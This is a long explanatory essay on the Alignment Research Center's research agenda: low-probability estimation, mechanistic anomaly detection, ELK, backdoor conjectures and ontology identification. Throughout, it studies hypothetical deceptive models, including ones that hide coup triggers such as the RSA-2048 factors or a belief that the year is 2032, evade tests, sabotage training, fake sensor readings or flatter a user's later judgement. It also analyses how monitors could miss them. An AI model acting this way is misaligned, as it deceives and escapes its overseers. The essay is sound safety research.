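ARC also has a stricter test of whether an explanation is complete, called surprise accounting. It adds up, in bits, the surprise of the facts the explanation uses and any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy. An explanation is complete only if the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied. The total for the ten-parameter network's explanation is about 40 bits, more than half of which come from the near-equality of a₀ and a₁. ARC thinks this plausibly matches what training had to achieve.

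Checking regions one at a time does not work for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially. For the 32-parameter network, researchers reduced the work by using approximate symmetries. For the 432-parameter network, they found a recognizable function for five of the 16 neurons. For example, one neuron holds roughly the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 are connected too densely for this approach, and the small errors in each description add up.

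The researchers learned enough to build a network by hand that solves the same task with 99% accuracy, but they could not find counterparts in their design for most of the trained network's neurons. Alignment Research Center staff have set matching sampling on the 432-parameter network as a public challenge and would consider it a major breakthrough, though GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters.

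This failure is not direct evidence against the MSP, because a suitable estimator could exist without anyone having found it. ARC also regards this work as a warm-up, since it ultimately wants algorithms to find the explanations. But an algorithm would still have to combine the five neurons' simple roles with the messier behaviour of the rest, and ARC doesn't yet know how to do that.

### A test on small transformers

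Before concentrating on random networks, ARC tried to estimate the probabilities of rare outputs from trained ones. Gabriel Wu (not the Wu of the cumulant paper) and Hilton compared several methods on small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Activation extrapolation, the method closest to ARC's approach, fits a probability distribution to a network's internal values and uses it to estimate the probabilities of outputs too rare to appear in a sample. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

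In importance sampling, researchers choose inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then correct for that choice. Suppose an output occurs once in a million ordinary inputs. If researchers sample the inputs that produce it 100,000 times more often than they ordinarily occur, the output will appear in about one run in ten. They then count each appearance as 1/100,000 of a hit, which gives the correct estimate of one in a million with far fewer runs than ordinary sampling would need.

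For the trained transformers in this test, searching for the right inputs worked better than analysing the network's internal values. This does not show that mechanistic estimation fails on trained networks, because activation extrapolation is only a simplified version of it and learns its distribution from samples. In a later talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton notes that methods using a network's internals still beat plain sampling, and describes how the team went on to study random MLPs and the MSP.

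One reason ARC doesn't settle for importance sampling is that somebody has to find the inputs that cause the failure. In one of ARC's examples, a model acts catastrophically only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. No practical search would find that input, but an estimator that analyzed the model's weights might still detect that the input would trigger the failure.

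## Which inputs would a guarantee cover?

The no-coincidence conjecture doesn't require a choice of inputs, because its property P concerns every string that ends in n zeros. But a probability of failure depends on how often each input occurs. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* therefore includes an input distribution D in the problem, along with the model and the kind of output that counts as a failure. Suppose a model fails exactly when a prompt asks about one rare chemical. If one prompt in a billion does so, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁹. If a chemical company then adopts the model with the same weights, and one prompt in a hundred asks about the chemical, the probability is 10⁻².

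In formal work, D is usually simple. The theorem about cumulant propagation assumes Gaussian inputs, and ARC states the MSP for uniformly random bits. Even when testing small transformers, Hilton and Gabriel Wu drew each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, which does not produce ordinary text. A deployed model receives contracts, code, web pages and messages from other programs. Nobody can write down how often each will occur, and the mixture changes as people find new uses for the model.

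### Three rare properties

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose an explanation of a model's weights reveals that the model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, all at once. Developers can afford to examine 10,000 real prompts, and each property appears in two of them. If the properties are independent, the probability of meeting all three in one prompt is

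(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹².

If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher.

The sample would show that extreme case, because the same two prompts would have all three properties. A weaker correlation could easily go unnoticed. If 1% of the extremely unkind prompts also have the other two properties, the probability that a prompt has all three is 2 × 10⁻⁶. That is 250,000 times the estimate based on independence, yet a sample of 10,000 prompts has only about a 2% chance of including such a prompt.

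Studying the model more closely might not help, because the correlation is a fact about what people write. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts this limit. If the model's weights represent the correlation, the explanation should include it, and otherwise ARC does not need to account for it. This standard makes some sense for a model waiting for an opportunity to take over, which needs some information about what the opportunity will look like, but it is much less useful for accidents. A chatbot that occasionally turns hostile probably has no information about how often users will provoke it, so developers would learn little about the real rate of hostility from an estimate based only on the information in the model.

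Matolcsi also doubts that the standard helps with a scheming model. When planning, such a model may use an explicit probability that its signal will appear. Extracting that probability is much the same problem as getting the model to report whether the diamond is in the vault, so ARC would face ELK again.

### Replacing the world with a network

Developers could get an exactly defined distribution by training a network to produce it. A generator G would take a list of random numbers z, drawn from a Gaussian distribution, and turn it into a realistic prompt, much as some image generators turn random noise into pictures. The model M would respond, and a third network C would serve as the catastrophe detector. The question would then be the value of

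Pr[C(M(G(z))) = 1] for Gaussian z.

All three networks have fixed weights, so this probability has an exact value even if no one can calculate it. Cumulant propagation solves a problem of the same form, finding an average output over Gaussian inputs, although these networks would be trained and far larger.

The formula is exact, but it may not describe real prompts accurately. In Matolcsi's example, G would produce prompts with all three properties at some definite rate, so the correlation would no longer be unknown. But G learned from a limited collection of real prompts, so even a perfect calculation of its rate could differ greatly from the rate among real users.

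In the comments on Matolcsi's critique, a reader asked whether ARC could avoid its difficulties by requiring everything to be formal. Matolcsi replied that this was part of the appeal of catastrophe detectors, but he doubted that it would help much. Some of his objections were about the detectors and whether such formal statements would be enough for ARC's plans, and the others were about inputs.

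A model may search the web or talk to people while it works. Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten words drawn at random from a dictionary and asking how likely it is to write at least a hundred words that end in a death threat. The prompts have an exact distribution, but Matolcsi still thinks the probability is impossible to estimate reliably. If ChatGPT can also search the web as it writes, that probability depends on what is on the internet, which the distribution of prompts leaves out.

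He also pointed out that ARC has to begin its explanation during pretraining, when a language model learns to predict text. At that stage, ARC has to explain the model's low loss on real documents, and he saw no formal statement that it could explain instead.

His last objection was a version of his worry about capacity allocation. A search for the best explanation of why C rarely reports a catastrophe might use much of its compute to explain why G produces the prompts it does, which M never needed to model.

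The reader disagreed that this was a separate problem. If ARC can explain any network with modest resources beyond those needed to train it, then it can explain G too, and developers have to train G anyway. But the reader conceded that G learned to predict real data, so explaining it raises the same difficulty as explaining pretraining. Matolcsi agreed and concluded that a formal generator "just passes the buck", because ARC eventually has to explain a network that learned from real-world data.

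Hilton also found a fully formal version of LPE uncompelling, for three reasons. Because M learned from real data, ARC would have to explain only the parts of M that matter to the formal event, rather than everything that contributes to its low loss. ARC would also have to hope that explaining a formal event never requires a fact about the world. Finally, a method restricted to formal inputs and formal catastrophes would have limited value even if it worked.

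### Facts with no explanation inside the model

Networks trained on real-world data learn empirical regularities, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The words often appear together because voters elected Barack Obama president in 2008, for political and economic reasons. A language model's weights need not contain that history, so an explanation of the model has to start from the regularity, as a proof starts from an axiom.

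ARC cannot also treat good behaviour in tests as an axiom. One model might pass the tests because it does what people ask, and another because it seeks power and predicts that behaving well will get it deployed. If "the model behaves nicely" is an axiom, the explanation of both models' behaviour is the same. To tell them apart, ARC needs to explain the second model's good behaviour by its goal and its reasoning about tests.

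Mark Xu of ARC argued that training already solves a similar problem. By lowering the loss, gradient descent arrives at a workable mixture of memorized facts and general rules. It memorizes that "Obama" follows "Barack" but connects the facts that apples fall and pears fall, without being told to treat them differently. Xu hoped to find a measure of explanation quality that treats a fact as an axiom only to the extent that gradient descent does. Such a measure would not treat deception as an axiom, because a deceptive model reasons its way to its behaviour.

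Matolcsi was not convinced by the analogy. He agreed that a preference for simple patterns, combined with data, can produce a capable model, but argued that such a model might still be scheming. The explanation must meet a harder requirement than the model did, because it has to account for scheming even if scheming doesn't improve performance, while leaving out the many other things that don't improve it.

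### What ARC would learn from data

When Matolcsi wrote his critique, ARC expected to accept even some logical facts without explanation, such as the chess players' rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. In 2026 Christiano called this scary, because anyone who accepts the queen's value without explanation could accept "the model tells the truth" in the same way. Under ARC's new plan, only facts about the data can go unexplained. The queen's value depends on the rules of chess and on the programs that are playing, so a mechanistic estimator should be able to estimate how much less often a program wins after losing its queen, and more accurately than by playing a set of games. No program determines that people write "Obama" after "Barack", so ARC would learn that from examples.

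In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accepts that ARC can describe the real world only through learned hypotheses, and that these must stay accurate on new data. This part of a guarantee would therefore depend on ordinary machine learning, however rigorous the analysis of the model.

Christiano relies on a preference for simple facts to keep "the model behaves nicely" out of the description of the data. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple enough to store in a tiny part of a model's parameters. As a fact about the data alone, "M behaves nicely on every prompt" would mean that M never receives a prompt on which it would misbehave. Stating that hypothesis requires describing M, which could take a trillion parameters. Christiano argues that no sensible learning method would adopt such a complicated account of where prompts come from.

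The argument works if ARC learns about the data without access to M. An estimator that already has M's weights could express the same hypothesis briefly by referring to them, so the hypothesis would no longer look complicated. ARC could prevent this by learning about the data before bringing in M. That separation is natural when prompts come from people unconnected to M, but less so when M's own writing is fed back to it as input.

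Christiano thinks ARC could test his proposal fairly quickly once it can explain purely computational networks. If ARC fails, he expects it to fail at explaining those networks.

### Has anything optimized the data to fool us?

In the June 2026 overview from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer defends learning about the data from samples, although this seems to violate ARC's rule against assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. Winer argues that sampling is necessary because no mechanistic analysis could reveal how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice. In Winer's view, gradient descent has optimized the model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, but sampling the data is safe because nothing has optimized the parameters of nature in this way.

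In Winer's simplest case, each input is a single number from a Gaussian distribution with a known standard deviation and an unknown mean. Researchers estimate the mean from samples, then calculate the model's average output over the resulting distribution. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the model fails on inputs above 4, which make up about three in 100,000. A thousand samples will probably contain no failures, so counting them would give an estimate of zero. But the same samples typically give the mean to within about 0.03, and therefore the failure rate to within about 13%.

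This works only because the researchers assumed a Gaussian curve. If one input in 10,000 instead belongs to a separate cluster around 10, the true failure rate is about four times higher, and a thousand samples have a 90% chance of missing the cluster. This can happen without anyone optimizing the data, so although Winer's premise rules out deliberate deception as a reason to distrust samples, it doesn't make common inputs informative about rare ones. Winer recognizes that ARC probably needs a prior, an initial assumption about which input distributions are likely, and suggests it might come from randomly chosen generative networks. ARC has spent very little time on these problems, though Winer now sees them as a series of bounded technical questions.

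Some data does come from people who want a model to fail. Winer's footnote to the premise reads "Modulo fears of data poisoning". Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of harmful examples in a model's data. Attackers can also wait until the model is in use. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) warns that users may search for inputs that cause catastrophic behaviour, with more resources than the developers spent on testing. A prompt that somebody spends a month constructing will not appear in a sample collected before they started.

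The post *ARC's research agenda* (2026), by a mathematician moving into AI safety, raises another difficulty. Models already write some of the text that other models read. Users paste AI answers into new prompts, search tools retrieve AI-written pages, and AI agents send each other messages. The mathematician gives no figures for how common this is, but argues that inputs increasingly come from optimized systems rather than from nature. The mathematician accepts that sampling such inputs still measures how common they are. The main objection is that they no longer reveal what people want.

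The danger that AI-written text poses to ARC's estimates depends on why a model wrote it. An AI-written web page about gardening is optimized, but not to defeat a safety estimate. Messages that one copy of M writes for other copies could be optimized for that purpose. If M is deceptive, the writer could leave out the signal for a coup whenever it suspects a test and include it later, so no sample from the testing period would contain it. Trusting those samples would mean trusting M's past behaviour, which ARC's method is supposed to avoid. ARC would have to include the writer in the system that it explains.

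### Distributions designed to cause failure

Developers can also use a D that is not meant to resemble real use. In ARC's scheme, one process adjusts D to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe while another trains the model to lower it. A low final estimate would then cover whatever distributions the first process could find.

A list of specific inputs is no help if testers can't find any that cause failures, but they may still be able to describe a distribution that includes some. Hilton imagines a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032. Testers could show it invented newspaper articles from that year, but a capable model might notice that the details were wrong. Hilton suggests randomizing the details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name. If three details each have a one in a thousand chance of convincing the model, about one set of articles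 in a billion will get all three right, so testers would be unlikely to come across one. But an estimator might find three neurons that each check one detail, and work out what the model would do if all three were active.

Matolcsi thinks this approach is promising in simple forms but very hard to carry out at the level ARC needs. Someone has to describe a complicated distribution of realistic inputs and suspect that the model might misbehave somewhere in it, without being able to point to an example. The breaker had a similar task for the vault, but could describe a single case. The estimates would also have to be reliable enough to train against.

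ARC thinks the estimates need not be precise, because even a deceptive model that is very good at recognizing tests will probably mistake a test for a real opportunity occasionally. If it does so only once in a trillion tests, it is still far more likely to cause a catastrophe than a harmless model, which would have to carry out a complicated plan by accident. A rough estimate of these small probabilities could therefore be enough to distinguish the two.

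### A trigger that nobody can produce

ARC's argument fails if the model can't mistake a fake trigger for the real one. For example, the model that waits for the prime factors of RSA-2048 before it attempts a coup can check any proposed factors by multiplying them, so fake ones won't set it off. Matolcsi expects that people will eventually have enough computing power to factor the number, and the model could have been in use for years by then.

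Hilton suggests that testers might define a distribution by a condition, even if they cannot produce an input that meets it. His example is the set of inputs that a hash function turns into a long string of zeros; such functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Similarly, testers could ask what the model does with a prompt that contains two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is RSA-2048. If an estimator could work with that condition, it might give a probability of catastrophe close to 1. But the testers would first have to think of RSA-2048, and a model could use any number of similar puzzles. MAD examines each input as it arrives, so the testers would not need to guess the puzzle, but ARC has no working version of MAD.

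If testers do not guess the puzzle, any distribution they write down will give the factors negligible probability. Each factor should have about 309 digits, and there are roughly 10³⁰⁵ primes of that size. Even if every test prompt contained one of these primes, chosen at random, each prompt would have about a 10⁻³⁰⁵ chance of containing a factor.

A perfect estimator would report that probability correctly, but training against its estimate would almost certainly leave the coup in place. Suppose the model's accidental failures have a total probability of 10⁻²⁰. A change to the weights that cut that total by a billionth would lower the estimate by 10⁻²⁹, while a change that removed the coup would lower it by only 10⁻³⁰⁵.

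## Who defines a catastrophe, and in whose concepts?

To estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, developers have to specify what counts as one. This is easy for a reversible circuit, where the event to count is any output that ends in n zeros. For the vault, somebody has to decide which situations count as the diamond being safe, and a capable model may represent those situations without using the concept of a diamond.

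### Translating between two sets of concepts

Christiano and colleagues call this translation problem ontology identification and treat it as a crucial part of ELK. Translation is easy when the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, because the reporter can check that record for the diamond.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) considers a predictor that simulates physics, in which a diamond is one stable pattern of atoms among many and appears on camera because it reflects light. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy that matches it atom for atom. The predictor may represent every step of the swap correctly, but the physics doesn't determine whether the diamond is still safe. An owner who plans to sell the diamond might accept the copy, while one who inherited it from a grandmother might not.

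In the Bayes-net test case, Christiano and colleagues expect each human concept to be some function of the predictor's variables, which an honest reporter can compute. A reader of their report asked why a Bayes net was a reasonable model of people, since they had defended that assumption only for the AI.

One of the report's authors answered that the assumption applied the worst-case rule to humans, since an alignment method shouldn't fail beings who did reason this way. The reader objected that a method that works for one kind of mind may fail for others, so the Bayes net might not be the worst case. The author explained that the breaker had chosen Bayes nets only for that round of the game. A builder who found a method that worked for them would win the round, and the breaker could then describe a messier human. Christiano and colleagues had also tried other simple minds, such as one that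 deduces everything from a set of axioms, and found that much the same counterexamples applied.

The reader accepted this account of the rules but remained a little wary of the report's references to concepts in a human's Bayes net. Assuming that humans reason with a Bayes net is a sound basis for rejecting methods, because a method that fails under that assumption cannot work in every case. The assumption is less useful for defining success with real people. If a human's Bayes net has a variable for the diamond's location, the reporter has a correct answer to give. But a real owner who hears about the atom-for-atom copy may not have decided yet whether the diamond is gone.

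### Letting a slower model decide

Researchers could avoid the translation if they already had a reliable catastrophe detector. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) describes how ARC thought developers might get one. They have a trusted weaker model, T, and an untrusted stronger model, U. Given enough time to reason about each action U proposes, T may be able to judge it reliably. An action then counts as catastrophic if T judges it to be so after this long reasoning. ARC thought that someone might build such a detector, but mostly used the assumption as a step towards methods that wouldn't need one.

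ARC often worked with a special case called safe distillation, in which U learns to give T's answers much faster than T can. An anomaly is any case where U's answer differs from the one T would give. This definition is exact and doesn't require anyone to describe a bad answer. If T needs an hour and U needs a second, checking every answer with T would take 3,600 times as long as producing it. ARC therefore wants a monitor that spots disagreements in about a second by examining U.

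Matolcsi doubts that the exact definition would help anyone build the monitor. In his example, T is minimax, an algorithm that chooses a chess move by following every possible continuation to the end of the game, and U is a strong chess network. Minimax defines a bad move exactly, for instance as one that turns a won position into a draw or a loss, but it would take far too long to run. U and minimax often choose the same move, and the monitor has to detect when U plays badly on purpose. ARC's rough idea was to match parts of U's computation to parts of T's that play the same role. But minimax only enumerates positions and compares results, and Matolcsi could not imagine any part of that process corresponding to activity in U's neurons.

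He thought more realistic pairs of models were no better. T may reason at length in words while U answers in a single pass through its network.

Matolcsi accepts that a monitor might exist in principle. U solves the same problems as T, so the right parts of U should contain enough information to predict T's answer. He doubts whether having T would help anyone find those parts, and he concludes that ARC would still have to recognize anomalies from examples. Using T as the definition also moves the question about concepts to T's training, where the trainers have to make sure that T judges cases like the atom-for-atom copy correctly.

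### Treating an unusual reason as the bad outcome

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is meant to work without any description of the bad outcome. Filan (2023) introduces an interview with Mark Xu of ARC by presenting MAD as a way to catch a treacherous turn, in which a model that has behaved well turns against its developers.

ARC's 2022 proposal defines safety by the usual reason why the diamond appears on camera. If a robber does something in the vault and the diamond still appears for that reason, ARC suggests that we can define the robber's action as "not stealing the diamond". Under this definition, swapping the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy counts as theft. A diamond's atoms normally stay in place because everyday disturbances are too small to move them. The swap is an enormous disturbance that somebody engineered to leave the same pattern, so the usual reason no longer applies.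 The test doesn't require a definition of a diamond, though an owner who only wants to sell the stone might disagree with the result.

An algorithm still has to work out which reasons are usual. ARC's method starts with a set of training cases in which tampering is rare, say at most 1% of cases. The algorithm divides its explanation of these cases into separate reasons and may discard any group of reasons that accounts for at most 1% of the total. It flags a new case if discarding one such group leaves nothing that explains the picture.

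Suppose one lock accounts for 60% of the diamonds that stayed safe in training. The algorithm can't discard that lock, so it passes a new diamond that the lock protects, but it flags a faked picture because it can discard tampering. If a hundred locks each account for 1% of the cases, the algorithm can discard any one of them, and it will flag every diamond that a single lock protects. ARC considers these false alarms manageable, since developers can make the training data cleaner and lower the threshold.

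New ways of protecting the diamond are a more serious problem. Matolcsi imagines a robber who sends in a swarm of nanobots to carry the diamond away. The AI builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, and the diamond drops back into place. The diamond is safe, but no training case worked like this, so the algorithm would probably flag it. Others at ARC agreed that such false alarms would happen but expected them only in outlandish situations. Matolcsi expected a false alarm whenever a robber brought a somewhat different drill. He wasn't sure the disagreement was meaningful, because ARC had no working algorithm whose behaviour they could predict.

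In the discussion under *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a reader, Vaniver, argued that important cases are typically novel. If an AI invents the first cure for some cancer, there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, but may *be* healthy for a new one. This correctly describes what people want from the cure. But to apply it, the algorithm has to identify which event in the model's chain from the drug to the camera is the patient being healthy, which is the problem of ontology identification again.

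### Using two sensors to find the right event

ARC suggests using more than one sensor to find the event. Suppose the vault has a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. In training, the two agree because both depend on the diamond being there. The nanobot defence changes why the diamond is there, but the sensors still agree because it is there. If a robber fakes both readings, they agree for some other reason.

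The algorithm would therefore require an explanation of why the sensors agree, as well as of each reading. But the robber is a common cause of both fake readings, so it could also explain why they agree. ARC's solution is to let the algorithm use the robber to explain each reading separately while leaving out the robber's effect on their agreement. The algorithm can leave out that effect because robbers were not what made the sensors agree in training, but it can't leave out the diamond's effect, so the nanobot defence passes and the fakes do not. ARC thought this looked plausible for simple kinds of explanation but mostly set it aside until it had a better idea of what an explanation is.

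### When the reason for a betrayal is the usual one

A scheming model presents the opposite difficulty, because its reason for betrayal may not be unusual. Matolcsi points out that such a model behaves well in training and later turns on its developers for the same reason, which is to gain power.

Christiano had considered a similar case in 2022, when Vikrant Varma suggested that deceptive reasoning might be part of the explanation of a model's normal behaviour. Suppose the model considers whether to tell the truth or betray its developers, and in training always decides to tell the truth. An explanation that replaces this decision with the fixed answer "tell the truth" accounts for the training behaviour equally well, but it doesn't account for a later lie, so the algorithm flags the lie.

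This reply works if the decision is a separate step in the model's computation and the explanation treats it as one. If the explanation contains only the general rule that the model does whatever brings it power, the lie follows from the rule and passes. Matolcsi adds that the model may have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training. If these were common enough, the algorithm could not discard the mechanism behind them. ARC acknowledges that the method depends crucially on how an explanation divides into parts, and it has no general rule for dividing one.

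### Looking for half-finished tampering

ARC also proposed a way to tell tampering from honest novelty, which relies on half-finished tampering looking incoherent. If an AI plans to lock the vault's doors and we delete half of the plan, the robber may get in, and every camera will show an empty vault. If the AI plans to fake the pictures from two cameras and we delete one of the fakes, one camera will show a diamond and the other won't. ARC would use the predictor to check what happens under partial versions of a plan, and reject the plan if any version gives contradictory pictures. The nanobot defence should pass, because half of it would either save the diamond or lose it, and the cameras would agree in either case.

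Matolcsi thinks this idea is clever and may be useful in some cases. A plan with 40 steps has about a trillion partial plans to test, but he expects an efficient search could handle that. He is more concerned about honest plans that fail the test. If a robber tries to tamper with the cameras and the AI defends each of them, deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras showing the truth and others showing a fake. ARC would reject this plan even though the AI did exactly what its owner wanted. ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution for it.

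The AI could also pass the test by hiring people to do the tampering. Deleting half of a hiring plan may mean that no tampering happens, so the pictures never contradict each other. ARC's response is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. For example, the algorithm might delete the fact that the hired workers will reach the second camera. Matolcsi never understood how this would work in general. An honest defence also relies on facts, such as gravity being constant, and he had no idea whether deleting that fact would make the predicted pictures incoherent.

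Plans that involve other people raise a further problem, which Matolcsi calls teleological explanation. We expect to find food in a shop because competent employees have the job of putting it there, and we rarely know more than that. A similar explanation for the vault would be that a competent AI has the goal of making the cameras show a diamond. This holds whether the AI guards the diamond or fakes the pictures. Some explanations have to refer to goals, but ARC had not told Matolcsi how much of an explanation may do so. Christiano's 2026 reply covers the case where an AI delegates to another AI it built. He agrees that nothing guarantees the new AI is aligned, and says that ARC's methods are for aligning systems in the current paradigm, not every system those systems might build.

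### Can anyone state MAD as a conjecture?

Nobody has yet stated MAD as a well-defined conjecture. In the June 2026 overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer adds that no one there seems able to explain how it would work. Christiano still expects explanations to help developers define training goals in terms of the causes of good results. But in *Returning to ARC* he says ARC has spent little time on this use of them recently, because he thinks finding explanations at all will be the main bottleneck.

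The Alignment Research Center's earlier *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* informally describes a possible version of such a conjecture. Under this version, if a computation can produce the same output in two clearly different ways, an efficient algorithm can always tell which way produced it on a given input.

ARC's hardest test of this claim comes from number theory. The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a number n is prime. It picks a random whole number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes, but so do some composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, because of coincidences involving their factors. For example, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 passes whatever a is.

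Suppose people define a prime as any number that passes the Fermat test, and ask an AI for a prime above 3 that is a multiple of 3. No such prime exists, but 561 meets the definition. ARC worries that an AI asked for actions with good-looking results could similarly find actions that involve tampering, especially when the real goal is hard to achieve.

A better test does catch 561. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, so 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only remainders whose squares leave 1, so 561 must be composite. The example therefore supports ARC's claim that different mechanisms are distinguishable. But people knew the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests without this weakness, and a learning algorithm might also find the weak test and miss the strong one.

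In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and sufficient to rule out undetected tampering. ARC had no clear counterexample, but this was limited evidence because nobody could say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct. ARC acknowledged that people might adjust the categories to avoid an awkward example.

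In the 2022 discussion, Ramana Kumar tried to describe a case in which a predictor might use an alien concept that matches our concept of a diamond in training but differs from it in some new situation. The usual explanation would then still account for the picture, although a person who understood the situation would say the diamond was gone. Christiano asked what was actually happening in the vault and how the network represented it. He could not construct a concrete case himself and thought one might be impossible.

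Kumar then tentatively suggested that the approach was unfalsifiable. In a counterexample, the predictor would have to know that the diamond was unsafe while the usual explanation for a safe-looking diamond still applied, and Kumar thought these two conditions conflicted. A precise definition of an explanation would let people check whether they do. Christiano agreed that everything would remain a bit vague until ARC had one.

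Westover has set out to find mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. The most precise ones are about backdoors, which are hidden special cases in a model, such as a rule to misbehave if the year is 2027.

Westover treats a function as a list of answers, one for each possible input. For every function in some class, a defender may blacklist a limited number of inputs as suspicious. When two functions in the class agree on almost every input, the blacklist should cover the inputs where they differ. One strategy is to blacklist the inputs where a function's answer is unpopular, meaning that most of the similar functions disagree with it. Westover argues that no defence works for the class if any function in it has too many unpopular answers, and loosely conjectures that a defender shouldn't need to blacklist much more than the inputs with unpopular answers.

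A small example shows how the strategy can miss something. Take four functions whose answers on six inputs are 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001. Suppose functions count as similar if they differ on at most three inputs, and each function counts as similar to itself. The first function is similar to the second and the fourth. They disagree with it on different inputs, so they never outvote it and it has no unpopular answers. The strategy blacklists nothing, even though both similar functions differ from the first on three inputs. Westover found this unsatisfying, partly because it depends on giving the function a vote on its own answers.

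These statements are about exactly defined objects and involve no human concept of harm, so they supply some of the precision that Winer found missing. But they concern only which answers a function gives, whereas MAD concerns why it gives them. Westover's condition on reasons is that an explanation should account for a model's low loss on ordinary inputs but not on the anomalous one. This condition uses a heuristic estimator that nobody has defined. It also relies on the hope that simple explanations of good behaviour won't also cover bad behaviour, and Westover is unsure whether that is true. A proof of the backdoor statements would therefore not give MAD the conjecture that Winer was asking for.

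### Deferring to the user's later judgement

Developers might avoid defining the bad outcome by letting people decide later. Winer writes that ARC needs a mathematically defined function, even a slow and impractical one, that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world. People have long tried and failed to capture morality in a short list of exact rules. Winer says the best current plans therefore have the AI defer to the user's future self, or to its own guess about what an idealized version of that self would want.

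Winer favours a modest version, in which the AI would help users stay safe and learn about the world according to their present preferences, and leave the questions they can't answer yet to their future selves. The AI would keep the vault's owner safe and informed, and the owner would not have to decide whether an atom-for-atom copy is good enough until the question came up.

An AI judged by its user's later opinion can influence that opinion. If it manages the user's savings, for example, it could earn their approval in ten years by investing well or by showing them only the flattering figures. Winer wants the AI to improve the world by the user's eventual standards without being rewarded for manipulating the user's opinion, and calls this a real technical problem. MAD might help, since it could detect when the world looks good only because somebody hacked the cameras. The plan for avoiding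 a definition of catastrophe would then depend on a method that ARC cannot yet state.

Winer thinks that if ARC's tools work at all, ARC can probably use them to train a model to defer in one of these ways. But ARC has not worked out how, and Winer expects nobody will be able to test the techniques for years. Winer considers this part of the agenda the most neglected, and few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field of alignment well enough to work on it.

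### An attempt to prove that the translation is impossible

Christiano and colleagues hoped that a reporter would need to answer only narrow factual questions, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and that people could then make the value judgements themselves. In 2022 a group of researchers responding to ARC's request for feedback challenged this neat separation of facts and values. They formally defined automated ontology identification and hoped to use the definition in an impossibility proof.

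Their definition begins with a yes-or-no question and an "easy set" of cases where people always answer it correctly. An automated ontology identifier uses labelled examples from the easy set to find a reporter inside a predictor. The reporter must meet two requirements:

- It never answers yes when the true answer is no.
- It answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

The reporter is allowed to answer no wrongly, so a very cautious one is acceptable as long as it can judge slightly more than people can. The identifier has to succeed only when the predictor already computes something close enough to the answer.

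The researchers argued that repeating this small step could lead much further. The reporter is never wrong when it answers yes, so its new answers are as reliable as the human ones. Researchers can add them to the easy set, train another predictor and find another reporter, which must answer yes in at least one more case. If a suitable predictor is always available, the process can stop only when the easy set includes every case. The reporter would then answer the question perfectly, however strange the situation.

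The researchers found this hard to believe because people revise their concepts in strange situations, and their values affect how they revise them. One gave the example of a paragliding event that distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without the local licence. The organizers could have extended their categories in several reasonable ways, and they chose one that suited their purposes. A perfect reporter would have to make such choices the way people would, so it would need to know their values. But the training data contained only factual answers about easy cases, and the researchers saw no other way for it to learn those values.

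The researchers acknowledged that they had not proved ontology identification impossible. Part of the gap is mathematical. One reader imagined a classifier that handles articles of up to 100,000 characters, then improved it by letting it ignore a space at the end of an article. Repeating this change lets the classifier handle articles one character longer each time, but only if they end in enough spaces. It can be repeated forever without helping with any other long article. The researchers agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed percentage of the remaining cases with each improvement.

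Other readers objected to the requirement that a yes never be wrong. No finite set of examples can justify complete certainty, and small errors accumulate over many rounds. If each new answer has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all of 10,000 answers are right is about 1 in 22,000. The researchers accepted that they should probably weaken the requirement, but suspected that a similar argument would apply to many weaker safety guarantees.

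The most important objection was that the definition did not match the problem ARC had posed. ELK concerns only clear questions whose answers the model already knows. The researchers had first limited their argument to cases where the question has a clear answer, which excludes a diamond ground to dust, but they then relied on cases where the question's meaning is unclear to argue that a perfect reporter would need to know human values. Another reader suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the unclear cases, and that an AI could choose plans where the diamond is unambiguously safe.

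The researchers replied that recognizing an ambiguous case can require knowledge of human values. Suppose a plan turns a diamond into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. The owner has lost nothing. If a robotic surgeon did the same to a dog, the dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use any food on Earth. A reporter trained on examples in which moving or rotating the dog is harmless might treat mirroring as equally harmless. To distinguish the dog's case from the diamond's, it would need information about what people want from each.

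The readers' objection shows that the argument doesn't prove ELK impossible, because ELK only requires a reporter that covers the clear cases. The dog example shows why that reporter could still be hard to build. Under the formal definition, people choose a set of cases with clear answers, but a reporter in use would have to tell on its own whether a case belongs to that set, even in situations nobody had thought of.

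## What did proofs leave open where formal results were obtained?

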